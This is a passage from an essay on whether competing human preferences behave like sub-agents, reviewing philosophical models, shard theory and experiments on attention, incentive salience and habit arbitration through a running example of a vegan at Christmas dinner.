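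Alexander applies this to willpower. Suppose a student's reasoning favours homework by 4 to 1, while her memory of past rewards favours a computer game by 10 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and she starts from even odds, multiplying them by Bayes' theorem gives odds of 4 to 10 for homework, so she plays the game. Then her teacher warns her that she will fail the class, and her reasoning now favours homework by 30 to 1. The odds become 30 to 10, and she does her homework. Alexander thinks this explains why good evidence often doesn't change what people do, but overwhelming evidence sometimes does. Many alcoholics, for example, know they should stop drinking but manage it only after their lives have fallen apart.

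Alcoholism also shows a limit of the comparison with evidence. If we know that a thermometer reads ten degrees too high, we subtract ten degrees. An alcoholic may know that his craving exaggerates the value of a drink, but knowing this doesn't weaken the craving. Alexander attributes this to an imbalance between brain regions that makes alcohol abnormally reinforcing. The imbalance gives drinking more influence without giving the drinker more reason to think it is best. That is closer to confidence as power, in the 2026 proposal's sense, than to confidence as probability.

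Sotala doubted that his view and Alexander's differed, since "the best thing to do" already depends on utility as well as probability. Another commenter said that markets, agents and Bayes' theorem can be different descriptions of the same mathematics. In Critch's result, for example, sub-agents bet their influence on each day's weather, and their influence shifts exactly as Bayes' theorem would shift the probabilities of two hypotheses that had made the same forecasts. We can describe this calculation as a contest between gamblers or as one mind learning about the weather, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the parts are agents.

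### Influences learned from reward

Sotala and Alexander leave open why a given situation should activate one preference rather than another. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which offers an explanation based on learning. When an action leads to reward, learning strengthens the processes that produced it in that situation. A child who reaches for a carton and tastes juice becomes more likely to reach for the next carton she sees. Pope and Turner use the term *shard* for a learned process that becomes active in certain contexts and then affects decisions. They thought most shards pursue goals about as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does, and they didn't think each shard had its own model of the world.

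On this theory, Bob's veganism is active in the supermarket because he learned to practise it there. If he became a vegan after leaving home, it should be weakest at his parents' table, where reward has never strengthened it. The 2026 proposal seems to predict the opposite, since his veganism is most threatened there.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found influences of roughly this kind in a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and by editing them they could partly control where the mouse went. The network had several goals that depended on context. It also represented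 the cheese goal redundantly, which can make a goal hard to remove even when no sub-agent is defending it.

In its summary of a symposium, MATS (2026) reports that researchers found single "preference vectors", directions in a language model's internal activity that control its choices. If one direction controls the choice, different considerations may add to or subtract from a common quantity, as bids do, with no need for negotiation. But the same summary reports that language models contain coherent "personas", which sound more like characters than like separate influences. Neither finding shows whether one influence ever acts to weaken another.

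### One agent with shifting reasons

Philosophers have gone further and explained shifting preferences without any competition between parts. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose that an agent ranks options by their properties but considers only some of those properties at a time. They call the properties that count at a given moment *motivationally salient*, and the set of them, M, is the agent's *motivational state*. Underneath is a *weighing relation*, a ranking of combinations of properties, which stays fixed while M changes. An agent in state M likes option x at least as much as option y if and only if

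{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

where ≥ means "ranks at least as high in the weighing relation".

Suppose Bob can eat the chicken his mother cooked or a lentil dish he brought. The lentil dish has property V (no animal died for it), and the chicken has property F (his mother made it for him). His weighing relation ranks having both properties first, then V alone, then F alone, then neither. Bob can be in any of four motivational states.

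| Properties in M | Lentils count as | Chicken counts as | Bob prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V only | V | neither | lentils |
| F only | neither | F | chicken |
| V and F | V | F | lentils |
| None | neither | neither | no preference |

In the supermarket, only V is motivationally salient, so Bob buys lentils. When he has just arrived at his parents' house, only F is salient, so he would rather have the chicken. If he then remembers the bird, V becomes salient too and his preference reverses. One fixed ranking produces all three preferences without sub-agents fighting for control.

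Under the table's weighing relation, the model also predicts that Bob will choose lentils whenever V and F are the only motivationally salient properties. The 2026 proposal doesn't make this prediction, because it allows context to change the confidence of two active preferences. Bob could therefore have both preferences in mind in two places and choose differently in each.

Dietrich and List do allow a way around this. Suppose both dishes also have property C, being part of Christmas dinner. Once C is motivationally salient, Bob compares the combination of V and C with the combination of F and C. His weighing relation might rank F and C higher, even though it ranks V above F when C isn't salient. He would then eat the chicken at Christmas and refuse it in a restaurant in July, with both preferences in mind each time.

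This freedom comes from the model's two axioms. Under the first, an agent is indifferent between options with the same motivationally salient properties. Under the second, the preference between two options doesn't change when a property that neither has becomes motivationally salient. Dietrich and List prove that an agent's preferences obey these axioms exactly when a single weighing relation can generate all those preferences, provided that whenever two motivational states are possible, so is the state containing only the properties they share. A stricter second axiom would also rule out preference changes when a property that both options have, such as C, becomes salient. Dietrich and List generally don't impose it, because they want to allow properties to affect one another's importance.

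With enough properties to choose from, we could explain almost anything Bob does. Broome's detailed descriptions of options had the same problem. Dietrich and List reply that the model becomes testable once we add hypotheses about which properties can be motivationally salient, when they are salient, or how the agent weighs them. Suppose an agent can consider at most three properties at once. An option either has or lacks each one, so there are at most 2³ = 8 combinations. If Bob ranked nine dishes with no ties while in a single state of mind, his ranking would refute the hypothesis.

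They also explain why new information can't account for every such change. Bob might switch between the two rankings every time he moves between his own kitchen and his mother's. If he switched because he was learning facts about the food, he would have little left to learn after a few visits, and he would not forget what he had learned when he went home.

But guilt is harder to explain with this model. Bob's preferences depend only on his present motivational state, so a past defeat can affect him only by changing which properties are motivationally salient now. Dietrich and List describe someone who loved rich food until he suffered from gallstones and now chooses food by whether it is healthy. "Having just eaten chicken" could similarly keep animal welfare motivationally salient for Bob, who would then prefer donating to a charity to keeping his money. The model can thus reproduce the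 sequence of events in *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* without sub-agents. But it doesn't explain why eating chicken has this effect or why a donation should end it, so we have to add both as assumptions about Bob's psychology.

The philosopher Schwarz criticises this same gap in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. We could predict her choice just as well by assuming that she chooses by the colour of the cup, which she doesn't care about. Choices in one situation therefore don't reveal which properties are motivationally salient. We could define the motivationally salient properties as the agent's reasons, but Schwarz points out that their connection to attention is then unclear.

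He adds that the model covers only reasons that distinguish the options. Staying dry is such a reason for carrying an umbrella. Rain is also a reason to carry one, but it rains whether or not we do. Likewise, the fact that Bob's mother cooked all day is a reason to eat the chicken, but it is true whether or not he eats it. It matters because it makes a refusal more hurtful.

### One agent switching goals

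The third version keeps competition but places all the planning in the host agent. It comes from a 2026 LessWrong discussion of how minds control their sub-agents. The opening post describes an agent that wants caffeine and starts a process to fetch coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and the agent decides on tea, the coffee process shouldn't keep trying to send the agent to a café. The post suggests that minds have learned to restrain such processes.

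One commenter doubted that he started any agents when he wanted coffee. It seemed to him that he had one system for working out how to get things, and that the goal controlling it kept changing. A few other goals served as checks against outcomes that would be too bad for them. He therefore thought sub-agency in people was mostly sequential. A second commenter, who had worked in computational neuroscience for a couple of decades, agreed. He argued that strategic thinking needs most of the brain's higher areas, so a brain can do only one piece of it at a time. Goals do compete in parallel for control, he said, but through simple learned associations. He admitted that the evidence was all indirect.

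His example was someone writing a comment on LessWrong. She has learned that forceful comments bring unpleasant replies and that insightful ones bring praise. As she imagines different drafts, the reward she expects rises and falls. One moment she wants to close the website, and the next she keeps rewording a sentence for far too long. Each feeling is a response to whatever she is imagining, and neither goal has a plan, even though it can feel like two parts of her are scheming against each other.

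Some readers disagreed. One described several "voters" in his head at bedtime. Some wanted to sleep because he was tired, some wanted to sleep because tomorrow had to go well, and others wanted to stay awake because sleeping would bring tomorrow sooner. They seemed to him to work against each other, though he allowed that they might add up to a single reward signal. Another reader argued that self-deception is a clear case of scheming, because people often seek status without quite knowing it. The neuroscientist replied that this can be effective without the multi-step reasoning he meant by scheming.

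The first commenter gave an example that is harder to explain away. Someone who was trying to save money wanted a pizza and felt tempted to buy it quickly, before noticing the cost. Buying it quickly would keep the competing preference for saving money latent. On the sequential view, the whole person does this while getting the pizza is their current goal. The neuroscientist accepted that people scheme in this way against their later selves. So the view still allows strategic conflict within the mind, but places it between the same agent at different times rather than between parts that exist side by side.

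Such a conflict can do damage. MATS mentions research showing that instances of one agent at different times can become stuck in stable, self-punishing loops because they distrust each other. Suppose laying out her running shoes in the evening takes Nora 1 unit of effort and is worth 5 units to her if she then runs. It is worth doing if she thinks the chance that she will run is above 20 per cent. With the shoes by the door she would run half the time, and without them she never runs. If she puts the chance at 10 per cent, she leaves the shoes in the cupboard, doesn't run, and has no reason to change her estimate, all without any of her preferences having to work against the others.

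### Whether anyone has acted

All these accounts, like the 2026 proposal, explain what Bob does by how his preferences interact. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) argues that some explanations of this kind leave out the person. She attributes to Hume a "Combat Model", in which reason and passion are separate forces struggling for control. She objects that an action has to come from the person as a whole. If Bob refuses the chicken only because his veganism overpowered his family feeling, the refusal is an event that happened in him, like a sneeze, rather than an action.

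Korsgaard prefers a "Constitutional Model", which she finds in Plato and Kant. An excerpt from her book *Self-Constitution*, which NonZeroSum posted online in *Kant and the Constitutional Model (Christine Korsgaard)*, explains how it works. An inclination proposes an action, such as eating the chicken for the pleasure of it. Reason then accepts or rejects the proposal based on whether the person could adopt it as a universal law, not on how strongly the person wants the chicken. Reason has this authority because the person's constitution gives it the job of ruling for the good of the whole, as a state's constitution gives jobs to its officials.

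A decision rule can also be a constitution, which is one answer to Korsgaard's objection. The objection applies best to winner-take-all, where the agent acts on the preference with the most confidence. When Bob averages his preferences, he eats only the side dishes, which neither preference ranks first. That result depends on both preferences and on the rule that combines them, so it is hard to say that one force inside him won. Dietrich and List's model has no contest between preferences, but whatever makes a property motivationally salient may still be a force working on Bob rather than a choice of his.

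Korsgaard could reply that averaging is only a more complicated mechanism, and that nobody has considered whether the result is a good reason for acting. But her own model also has to explain the many people who decide to stop drinking and don't. If a strong enough craving can defeat reason's decision, reason seems to be just another competing force, and if nothing can defeat it, their drinking needs a different explanation. A defender of competing preferences can also accept her account of what counts as an action and still hold that bids determine how bodies move. Perhaps reasoning to a decision is itself something the brain does by weighing bids.

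Her political comparison also raises a problem for Ngo's coalitions. Suppose that of 100 people founding a state, 98 want majority rule and two want to be ruled by Solomon. The 98 can't settle this by outvoting the two, because majority rule is what they disagree about. Ngo's sub-agents would likewise need a way to choose a decision rule before they had one. In Korsgaard's reading of Kant, a constitution can be legitimate even if the power that set it up was not, provided that officials now act only as delegates under its laws. A defender of Ngo could similarly say that Bob's way of making decisions can be his own even if he picked it up from his parents without any part of him agreeing to it.

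### When a preference would count as an agent

Some of this dispute is about what the word "agent" means. The commenter who described one system with changing goals admitted that he sometimes calls bacteria agents, and by that standard most of Bob's drives would qualify. But the 2026 proposal and Ngo's theory need a stricter standard, since they explain people's behaviour by struggles for power. For their purposes, we can call a preference an agent if it acts now to gain or keep influence later.

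Hunger fails this test because its growth after a missed lunch doesn't depend on whether growing would help it prevail at dinner. The phone habit fails for the same reason, since reward strengthens it whether or not the added strength helps it prevail over other preferences. Bob's preference for donating also fails, since it becomes latent again once satisfied.

Strategic behaviour by the whole person isn't enough to show that preferences are sub-agents either. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who won't go into a bar, because he predicts that the tempting properties of wine would become motivationally salient there and reverse his preference. Staying out preserves the influence of his wish to stay sober, but his own foresight is enough to explain why he does it.

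To call Bob's veganism an agent, we would have to find behaviour that protects its future influence and that Bob's own plans don't explain. Suppose old friends invite him to a dinner where all the food is vegan. They gave up veganism years ago and tend to win others over. Bob wants to go and has no wish to protect his principles from argument. An ordinary preference for not harming animals gives him no reason to stay away, since the dinner harms none. Suppose he nevertheless forgets to reply, double-books the evening when they ask again, and happily goes to other dinners where nobody would change his mind. Then something in him is behaving as if his future veganism were at stake.

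## Do attention and confidence decide which preference wins?

The 2026 proposal *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* suggests that confidence gives a preference power over its competitors, and that salience partly determines how much. Both claims matter even if preferences are not agents. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested similar claims in the laboratory, mostly on choices between snacks or small sums of money. They usually control attention to an option, such as a chocolate bar, rather than to a preference, so their results apply to Bob only indirectly.

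### A model in which looking changes the choice

Much of this research uses the attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, developed to explain how people choose between two foods on a screen. The model assumes that the brain keeps a running score, x, which starts at 0. If x reaches +1 the person takes the food on the left, and if it reaches −1 the food on the right. Every millisecond, x changes by

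d(r_left − θ × r_right) + ε while the person looks left, and

d(θ × r_left − r_right) + ε while the person looks right.

Here r_left and r_right are the person's ratings of the two foods, d sets the speed, and ε is random noise that averages zero. The number θ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of whichever food the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, where the person looks makes no difference.

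Krajbich and colleagues asked 39 people to rate 70 foods from −10 to 10. Each person then made 100 choices between pairs of foods they didn't dislike, while a camera tracked their eyes. They then ate the food they had picked in one randomly selected choice. People chose the food they had rated higher only 78 per cent of the time. The model fitted the group's choices best with d = 0.0002, θ = 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per millisecond. When the researchers fitted it to each person separately, θ averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of the 39.

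Suppose Nora rates the crisps on the left at 6 and the chocolate on the right at 7. While she looks at the crisps, x rises on average by 0.0002 × (6 − 0.3 × 7) = 0.00078 per millisecond. While she looks at the chocolate, it falls on average by 0.0002 × (7 − 0.3 × 6) = 0.00104 per millisecond. She looks at the crisps for 600 milliseconds, the chocolate for 500 and the crisps again for 800. Without noise, x would rise to 0.468, fall to −0.052 and rise again to 0.572. If noise adds 0.43 by then, x reaches 1 and Nora takes the crisps, although she likes chocolate more. That much noise is quite ordinary, since the standard deviation over 1.9 seconds is 0.02 × √1900, or about 0.87. With θ = 1 and no noise, x would have been −0.38, in favour of the chocolate.

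Looking at an option doesn't always make people more likely to choose it. If Nora rated the two foods at −6 and −7, the same equations would push x away from the food she was looking at. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* cites evidence that people choose an item more often if they look at it for longer, unless they find it aversive, in which case they choose it less often. Looking longer at the roast chicken might therefore make Bob less likely to eat it.

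We can't tell from the eye movements alone whether looking at a food made people choose it or wanting the food made them look. Krajbich and colleagues had some reason to favour the first explanation. People looked first at the food they had rated higher no more often than chance, and the length of their later looks at a food, apart from the last, didn't depend on how highly they had rated that food. But stronger evidence has to come from experiments that control where people look.

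### Controlling where people look

Bhatnagar and Orquin (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*, combined 18 articles on experiments of this kind. When experimenters steered people's attention towards an option, people chose it 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The 2022 version of the paper separated three ways of steering attention. People chose an option 54.1 per cent of the time when they saw it for longer, and 53.2 per cent when they looked at it last. When they looked at it first, they chose it 50.7 per cent of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. The analysis found signs of a slight publication bias, and correcting for it made the effects a little smaller.

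Attention influences choice, but it changes about three or four in a hundred close decisions. The model with θ = 0.3 suggests a bigger effect. Suppose Nora rates two foods at 5 each and has to choose after looking at one for 1,250 milliseconds and the other for 750. The extra 500 milliseconds move x by 0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 5) × 500 = 0.35, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.89. If her choice depends only on whether x is above or below 0, she picks the food she saw for longer about 65 per cent of the time. This rough calculation ignores the barriers, and the experiments differed in how they controlled attention, but the gap between 65 and 54 per cent is large.

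Le Pelley and Newell (2026), in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, used a subtler method. Students chose between a certain number of points and a 50 per cent chance of a larger number. On the critical trials, the computer secretly made one option the target. It told the student to choose once they had looked at the target's side of the screen for at least 750 milliseconds in total and at the other side for at least 250. Students were therefore nearly always looking at the target when they had to decide, although they hadn't looked at it for longer overall. After each choice, the computer made the chosen option less generous and the other more generous, until it had found roughly where the student was indifferent between them.

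When the target was the certain option, students treated 100 certain points as equal to a 50 per cent chance of 283. When the target was the gamble, they needed only a 50 per cent chance of 266. The difference appeared in both experiments, which had 217 participants in total, but it was small relative to how much it varied between people (0.33 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.26 in the second). The first experiment mixed the two kinds of trial, so Le Pelley and Newell conclude that the prompt affected single decisions rather than anyone's general attitude to risk. The 2026 proposal defines salience as how consistently a preference comes up, and we can't learn much about that from a single well-timed look.

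Le Pelley and Newell expect such prompts to work only when people are unsure what they want. Hardly anyone would turn down a guaranteed 100 dollars for a 50 per cent chance of 50 dollars just because they had looked at the gamble last. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because the easy choices they included had no target. If they are right, attention will affect Bob's choice most when his two preferences are almost equally strong.

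Habits of attention can also carry over from one task to another. In *The spillover effects of attentional learning on value-based choice*, by Gwinn, Leber and Krajbich, people first searched for a target that appeared more often on one side of the screen. When they later chose between foods, they tended to pick food on that side. This is closer to salience in the proposal's sense, because what people had learned to attend to affected a later decision. But they had learned to attend to a side of the screen, which has no goals of its own as a sub-agent would.

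Two other findings suggest that these effects come from a general feature of how people compare things. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that directing people's attention biased their judgements about what they saw, much as the model predicts, although these judgements didn't involve competing preferences. *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases* (Eum, Dolbier and Rangel, 2023) reports that the bias in choices is about half as large when people can see the other option out of the corner of their eye. Perhaps Bob's veganism would likewise lose less influence if it were at the back of his mind than if he weren't thinking of it at all, but this is only an analogy.

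### Looking at what we have already chosen

Controlling people's attention has only small effects on what they choose, even though looking and choosing are strongly connected when people look where they like. To explain this difference, Zylberberg, Krajbich (who helped create the model) and Shadlen (2026) propose in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* that people often look at a food because they have already chosen it.

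They tested two predictions of the original model on data from six earlier experiments with food. The first follows from the equations. Looking left instead of right changes the speed of the score by

d(1 − θ)(r_left + r_right)

so attention should matter more when people like both foods. For foods rated 6 and 7, the change is 0.0002 × 0.7 × 13 = 0.00182 per millisecond, but for foods rated 1 and 2 it is only 0.00042. People's last look should therefore predict their choice better when both foods are attractive. In the four experiments with suitable data, it predicted the choice no better, and sometimes worse.

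The second prediction is that if attention causes people to choose the food they rated lower, they must usually have looked at it for an unusually long time. A higher-rated food could win without this help. But in every dataset, the time people spent looking at the chosen food, minus the time they spent on the other, was about the same whether they chose the lower-rated food or the higher-rated one. Zylberberg and colleagues point out that errors in the ratings could hide a difference, since someone who chooses the food she rated lower may actually prefer it.

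In their alternative model, attention has no effect on the decision. About a third of a second after a person decides, her eyes move to the chosen food, usually before she presses the key. This explains why people tend to be looking at the food they choose. The model also predicts that people's eyes will continue to move to the chosen food after the key press, and the recordings confirm this.

But their model can't explain everything either. In trials where people looked back and forth only once or twice, looking longer at the first food made them more likely to choose it, even though they had looked at the other food in between. A model that combined both effects still failed the second prediction. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* provides some evidence that attention acts during a decision. Looking at an option amplified signals of its accumulated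 value in a frontal area involved in preparing movements, and to some extent in a second frontal area. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that looking probably influences the choice early on and reflects it later.

Salience could mislead us about Bob's preferences in the same way. If we asked him what was on his mind just before he refused the chicken, he might say animal suffering. That thought may have led him to refuse, or he may have already decided and been thinking about animals because he was preparing to explain himself to his mother. Reports of what people were thinking about as they chose therefore can't confirm the proposal's prediction that salience comes first and adds to a preference's power.

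The same paper also mentions models in which people compare options one feature at a time, as their attention moves between features such as taste and calories. These models may be closer to Bob's case. The features play much the same part as the motivationally salient properties in Dietrich and List's theory, so the models need only one agent with shifting attention. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that such models could also explain why people sometimes choose against their ratings, but leave testing this to future work.

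### Snacks, bets and principles

Most of these experiments are about crisps and gambles, whereas Bob's veganism is a principle and part of how he sees himself. But the prompt that Le Pelley and Newell used comes from an experiment on morality. In 2015, Philip Pärnamets and colleagues showed people moral questions with two possible answers. The computer picked one answer at random and prompted the person to decide once they had looked at it for long enough. People tended to choose that answer, although they hadn't noticed that their gaze controlled the timing.

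Later attempts to repeat this result have had mixed results. In 2018, Newell and Le Pelley reported that the method biased people's perceptual judgements but not their complex moral ones. The perceptual effect was 0.53 standard deviations, larger than either effect they later found for gambles. In 2020, J. Benjamin Falandays and Michael Spivey reported a successful replication with moral questions. The method may have a small effect on moral judgements, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for an effect on snack choices.

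Even a solid effect on moral questions would not tell us much about what Bob will do at Christmas dinner. Participants who pick an answer on a screen give up nothing and may never have thought about the question before. Bob has refused meat for years, and refusing his mother's chicken will hurt her, so he has to choose between a long-held principle and a close relationship, which no participant had to do. If attention mainly affects people who are unsure, it should have the least effect on commitments like Bob's, except when two of them conflict.

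Suppose attention could nevertheless raise the weight of Bob's veganism from 0.60 to 0.64. This is only an illustration, because the experiments measure how often people choose an option, not the weights of their preferences. With the earlier scores for his dinner, averaging would still make him eat just the side dishes, and winner-take-all would still make him refuse. His behaviour would change only under random draws, where he would refuse 64 per cent of the time instead of 60. How much salience matters therefore depends on both the decision rule and the size of the effect.

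### What draws attention

The proposal requires preferences to attract attention as well as benefit from it. Robert Desimone and John Duncan's influential 1995 theory of attention, the *biased competition* hypothesis, describes how they might. González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2024), in *Attention is all they need*, explain that on this theory the things we perceive compete for processing in the brain and for control of what we do. A loud noise or a bright colour can win because the brain responds to it strongly. A person's goals can also help a less striking object win, as when someone waiting for a message checks a phone that hasn't lit up. When an object gains an advantage in one brain area, the advantage spreads to connected areas, so the whole system tends to settle on the same object.

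Attention is the outcome of many local contests between stimuli. These contests need no planning, and no part of the brain directs them. Goals affect the result by favouring some stimuli over others, so Bob's veganism could make him notice the gelatine in a jelly without having any aim of staying on his mind. This fits the view that preferences compete without being sub-agents, although it doesn't rule out a sub-agent that learns to exploit the process.

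People's surroundings also strongly influence what they pay attention to. *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* (2021) combined 122 measurements of how different factors affect people's eye movements when they make decisions. Visual factors, such as an option's position, its size and how much it stands out, had at least as much effect as cognitive factors such as preferences. A supermarket can therefore make a preference salient by moving a product to eye level.

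What people look at also depends on what they are trying to do. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* describes an experiment in which people sometimes had to pick the food they liked more and sometimes the one they liked less. In both cases, they looked more at the food they were supposed to pick. If value itself attracted attention, they would have looked more at the food they liked more each time. The paper concludes that attention helps people gather evidence relevant to their current goal. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: towards the end of a decision, people look at whatever they have selected. Under both explanations, whether a strong preference holds a person's attention depends on the task.

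But experience can teach people to attend to things that no longer matter. In 2011, Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis paid people for finding circles of particular colours. Later, the same people had to look for a different shape, and colour had nothing to do with the task or the pay. A circle in one of the previously rewarded colours still slowed them down. Psychologists call this *value-driven capture*. A colour can capture attention this way because it once predicted a reward, even if it is now no more useful than anything else on the screen.

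A valuable distraction can also make decisions worse. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* examined choices in which a third option appeared beside two others. A valuable third option drew people's attention and made them less accurate. The paper did not replicate an earlier study's finding that people choose more accurately between two options when the third is valuable. Like the student's worry described earlier, the third option takes up attention at the person's expense. But here past reward and present value explain the outcome, without assuming that the third option is trying to be noticed.

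### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory of *incentive salience* connects attention more directly to motivation. It distinguishes "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts. People tend to want what they enjoy, but wanting and liking depend on partly different brain processes, and dopamine has much more to do with wanting than with liking.

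Cindy Wyvell and Berridge separated the two in rats in 2000. The rats had learned to press a lever for sugar and had separately learned that a cue meant sugar was coming. The researchers then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, into the nucleus accumbens, a brain area. When the cue appeared, the rats worked harder at the lever than they did without the drug. Yet when they tasted sugar, their mouth and tongue movements showed no extra pleasure. The drug had increased the cue's effect on their behavior without making the sugar more pleasant.

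A 2013 experiment by Berridge and Mike Robinson shows how fast a cue can gain this power. Rats learned that when a metal lever appeared, extremely salty water would be squirted into their mouths, and they turned away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted the salt while they needed it. A latent preference became active as soon as the body's state changed, before any new reward could have strengthened it.

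These experiments support an important part of the 2026 proposal, because they show that what makes a preference powerful can differ from what makes satisfying it good for the host. Berridge and Terry Robinson use the theory to explain addiction, in which someone may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more, or even less. However, their theory describes the salience of a cue or reward at a particular moment, not how regularly a preference comes to mind. Someone who hardly ever thinks about cigarettes can still crave one strongly on smelling smoke.

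The results also fit bidding accounts, in which a brain system gains control by sending a stronger signal. The amphetamine was an outside intervention that strengthened the signal, so the effect didn't require the rats' preference for sugar to learn that dopamine would help it or to act to get more. The experiments therefore explain how one preference could overpower another, but they give no reason to call a preference a sub-agent.

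### When the more certain system takes over

Research on the proposal's other claim, about confidence, comes from the study of habits. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will usually stop if the food then makes it ill, but after very long training it may carry on. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained this by two systems in the brain. A *model-based* system plans by working out what each action will lead to. A *model-free* system stores a value for each action, based on how well it has turned out in the past, without recording why.

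Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the planning and habit systems each track how uncertain their own estimates are, and that the less uncertain system controls the action. Planning makes good use of a few experiences but becomes unreliable over many steps. Habit relies on stored values, which need more experience but are easy to use once they are accurate. Planning therefore controls behaviour early in training and habit takes over later. But a stored value doesn't change when the food becomes poisonous, because the rat has to press the lever and suffer the result before it can update the value.

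Suppose Nora always takes the same turning on her way home. Her habit gives the turning a value of 9, with a variance of 1. She hears on the radio that the road might be closed, so her planning system gives it a value of 3, with a variance of 4. Under the 2005 proposal, she uses the more certain estimate and treats the turning as worth 9. If her brain instead averaged the two, weighting each by its precision (the inverse of its variance) as in active inference, the news would lower the value to (1 × 9 + 0.25 × 3) / 1.25 = 7.8, which is still closer to the habit's estimate.

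Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty looked for such a process in people in 2014. Participants made two choices in a row to reach tokens worth money while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers varied how predictably a choice led to the next stage, and whether every colour of token paid or only one. In their model, the planning and habit systems shared control, and the one whose recent predictions had been more accurate got more of it. Activity in two regions at the front of the brain tracked how reliable each system was and how the two compared. When the planning system had more control, the connection between these regions and areas that store habitual values changed, which suggests that the brain gives control to planning by holding habit back.

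Brain scans can't show that these regions cause the switch. In 2019, Weissengruber, Lee, O'Doherty and Ruff passed a weak electric current through the scalp over one of them and found they could shift the balance towards planning or habit, depending on the type of current.

Other evidence makes it less certain that people's behaviour divides sharply between two systems. The 2005 proposal set out to explain why longer training produces stronger habits in animals, but in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce this effect in people. In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found that people who received clearer instructions for a widely used two-stage task relied almost entirely on planning. Some apparent habits in such tasks may come from people planning with a mistaken idea of the rules. The task differed from the one in the 2014 brain-imaging study,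 but the result weakens the general case for constant competition between two systems.

### Certainty and weight

If the theory of arbitration is right, confidence decides which part of the brain controls an action, but this confidence differs from the kind in the 2026 proposal. Nora's two systems both want to get her home, and driving down the road would show which of them was right. Bob's two preferences have different standards for a good dinner, so no such test could settle their conflict, as with Ngo's auctions.

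The more certain prediction can support the preference with less weight. Bob is almost sure that refusing the chicken will hurt his mother. He is much less sure that refusing will spare any animal, since this one is already dead and his family may buy another next year whatever he does. Under a rule that gave control to the more certain prediction, he would eat the chicken. But he might care so much about animals that even a slight chance of sparing one outweighs his mother's disappointment, or he might object to eating animals whether or not it changes anything. In either case, he would refuse because of what he values, despite being less sure that refusing will do any good.

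The model in the 2014 study is more like Ngo's coalitions than like rivals seizing power. Like his markets and auctions, it allocates control by past accuracy, so a signal of certainty would not by itself give a system more control. But the two systems don't bargain over this rule or have separate goals to protect, and the method works only because both aim at the same reward. It could determine which of Bob's preferences better predicts how his mother will react, but not how much her reaction should count.

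## Does a defeated preference fight back?

The 2026 proposal's case for sub-agents rests on three predictions about Bob after Christmas dinner. If he eats the chicken, his veganism should stay on his mind, push him to satisfy it some other way, such as by donating, and become latent again once he has done so. Psychologists have tested versions of all three predictions, usually without sub-agents in mind.

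### Memory for unfinished tasks

In 1926 the psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed that forming an intention creates an inner tension that lasts until the person carries out the intention. Zeigarnik (1927), in *On Finished and Unfinished Tasks*, asked whether this tension also affects memory. She gave 32 children and adults about twenty small tasks each and interrupted half of the tasks. On average, they later recalled 1.9 times as many interrupted tasks as finished ones.

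Later psychologists had trouble repeating this result, known as the Zeigarnik effect. Ghibellini and Meier, in *Interruption, recall and resumption* (2025), combined 38 publications and pointed out a flaw in the original measure, which averages each person's ratio of interrupted to finished tasks recalled. If one person recalls 8 interrupted tasks and 4 finished ones, and another recalls 4 and 8, their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though together they recalled 12 tasks of each kind. Dividing one group total by the other gives 1. By this measure, Zeigarnik's own figure drops to 1.61 and the average for all 38 publications is 0.99, so people generally remember unfinished tasks no better than finished ones.

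The ratio was 1.07 when experimenters kept the atmosphere relaxed and 0.88 when they presented the tasks as a test of ability. Ghibellini and Meier suggest that some people find a test threatening and recall their successes instead. Eating the chicken threatens Bob's picture of himself, so he too might put it out of his mind.

The urge to finish a task is more reliable than the memory effect. Maria Ovsiankina, who also worked with Lewin, reported in 1928 that people tend to go back to interrupted tasks without being told to. In the 21 publications Ghibellini and Meier found on this Ovsiankina effect, people went back about 67 per cent of the time. One of them, from 2020, interrupted 875 people playing an online game with a message to wait a minute because of a network problem. About 74 per cent dismissed the message and played on.

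These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often people would take up the same task if they had never started it. Ghibellini and Meier compare the 67 per cent with a chance rate of 50 per cent, but there is no particular reason to expect that people with free time would take up the task half the time. They acknowledge that the experiments differ too much to give a proper baseline, and they treat the figure as indicative.

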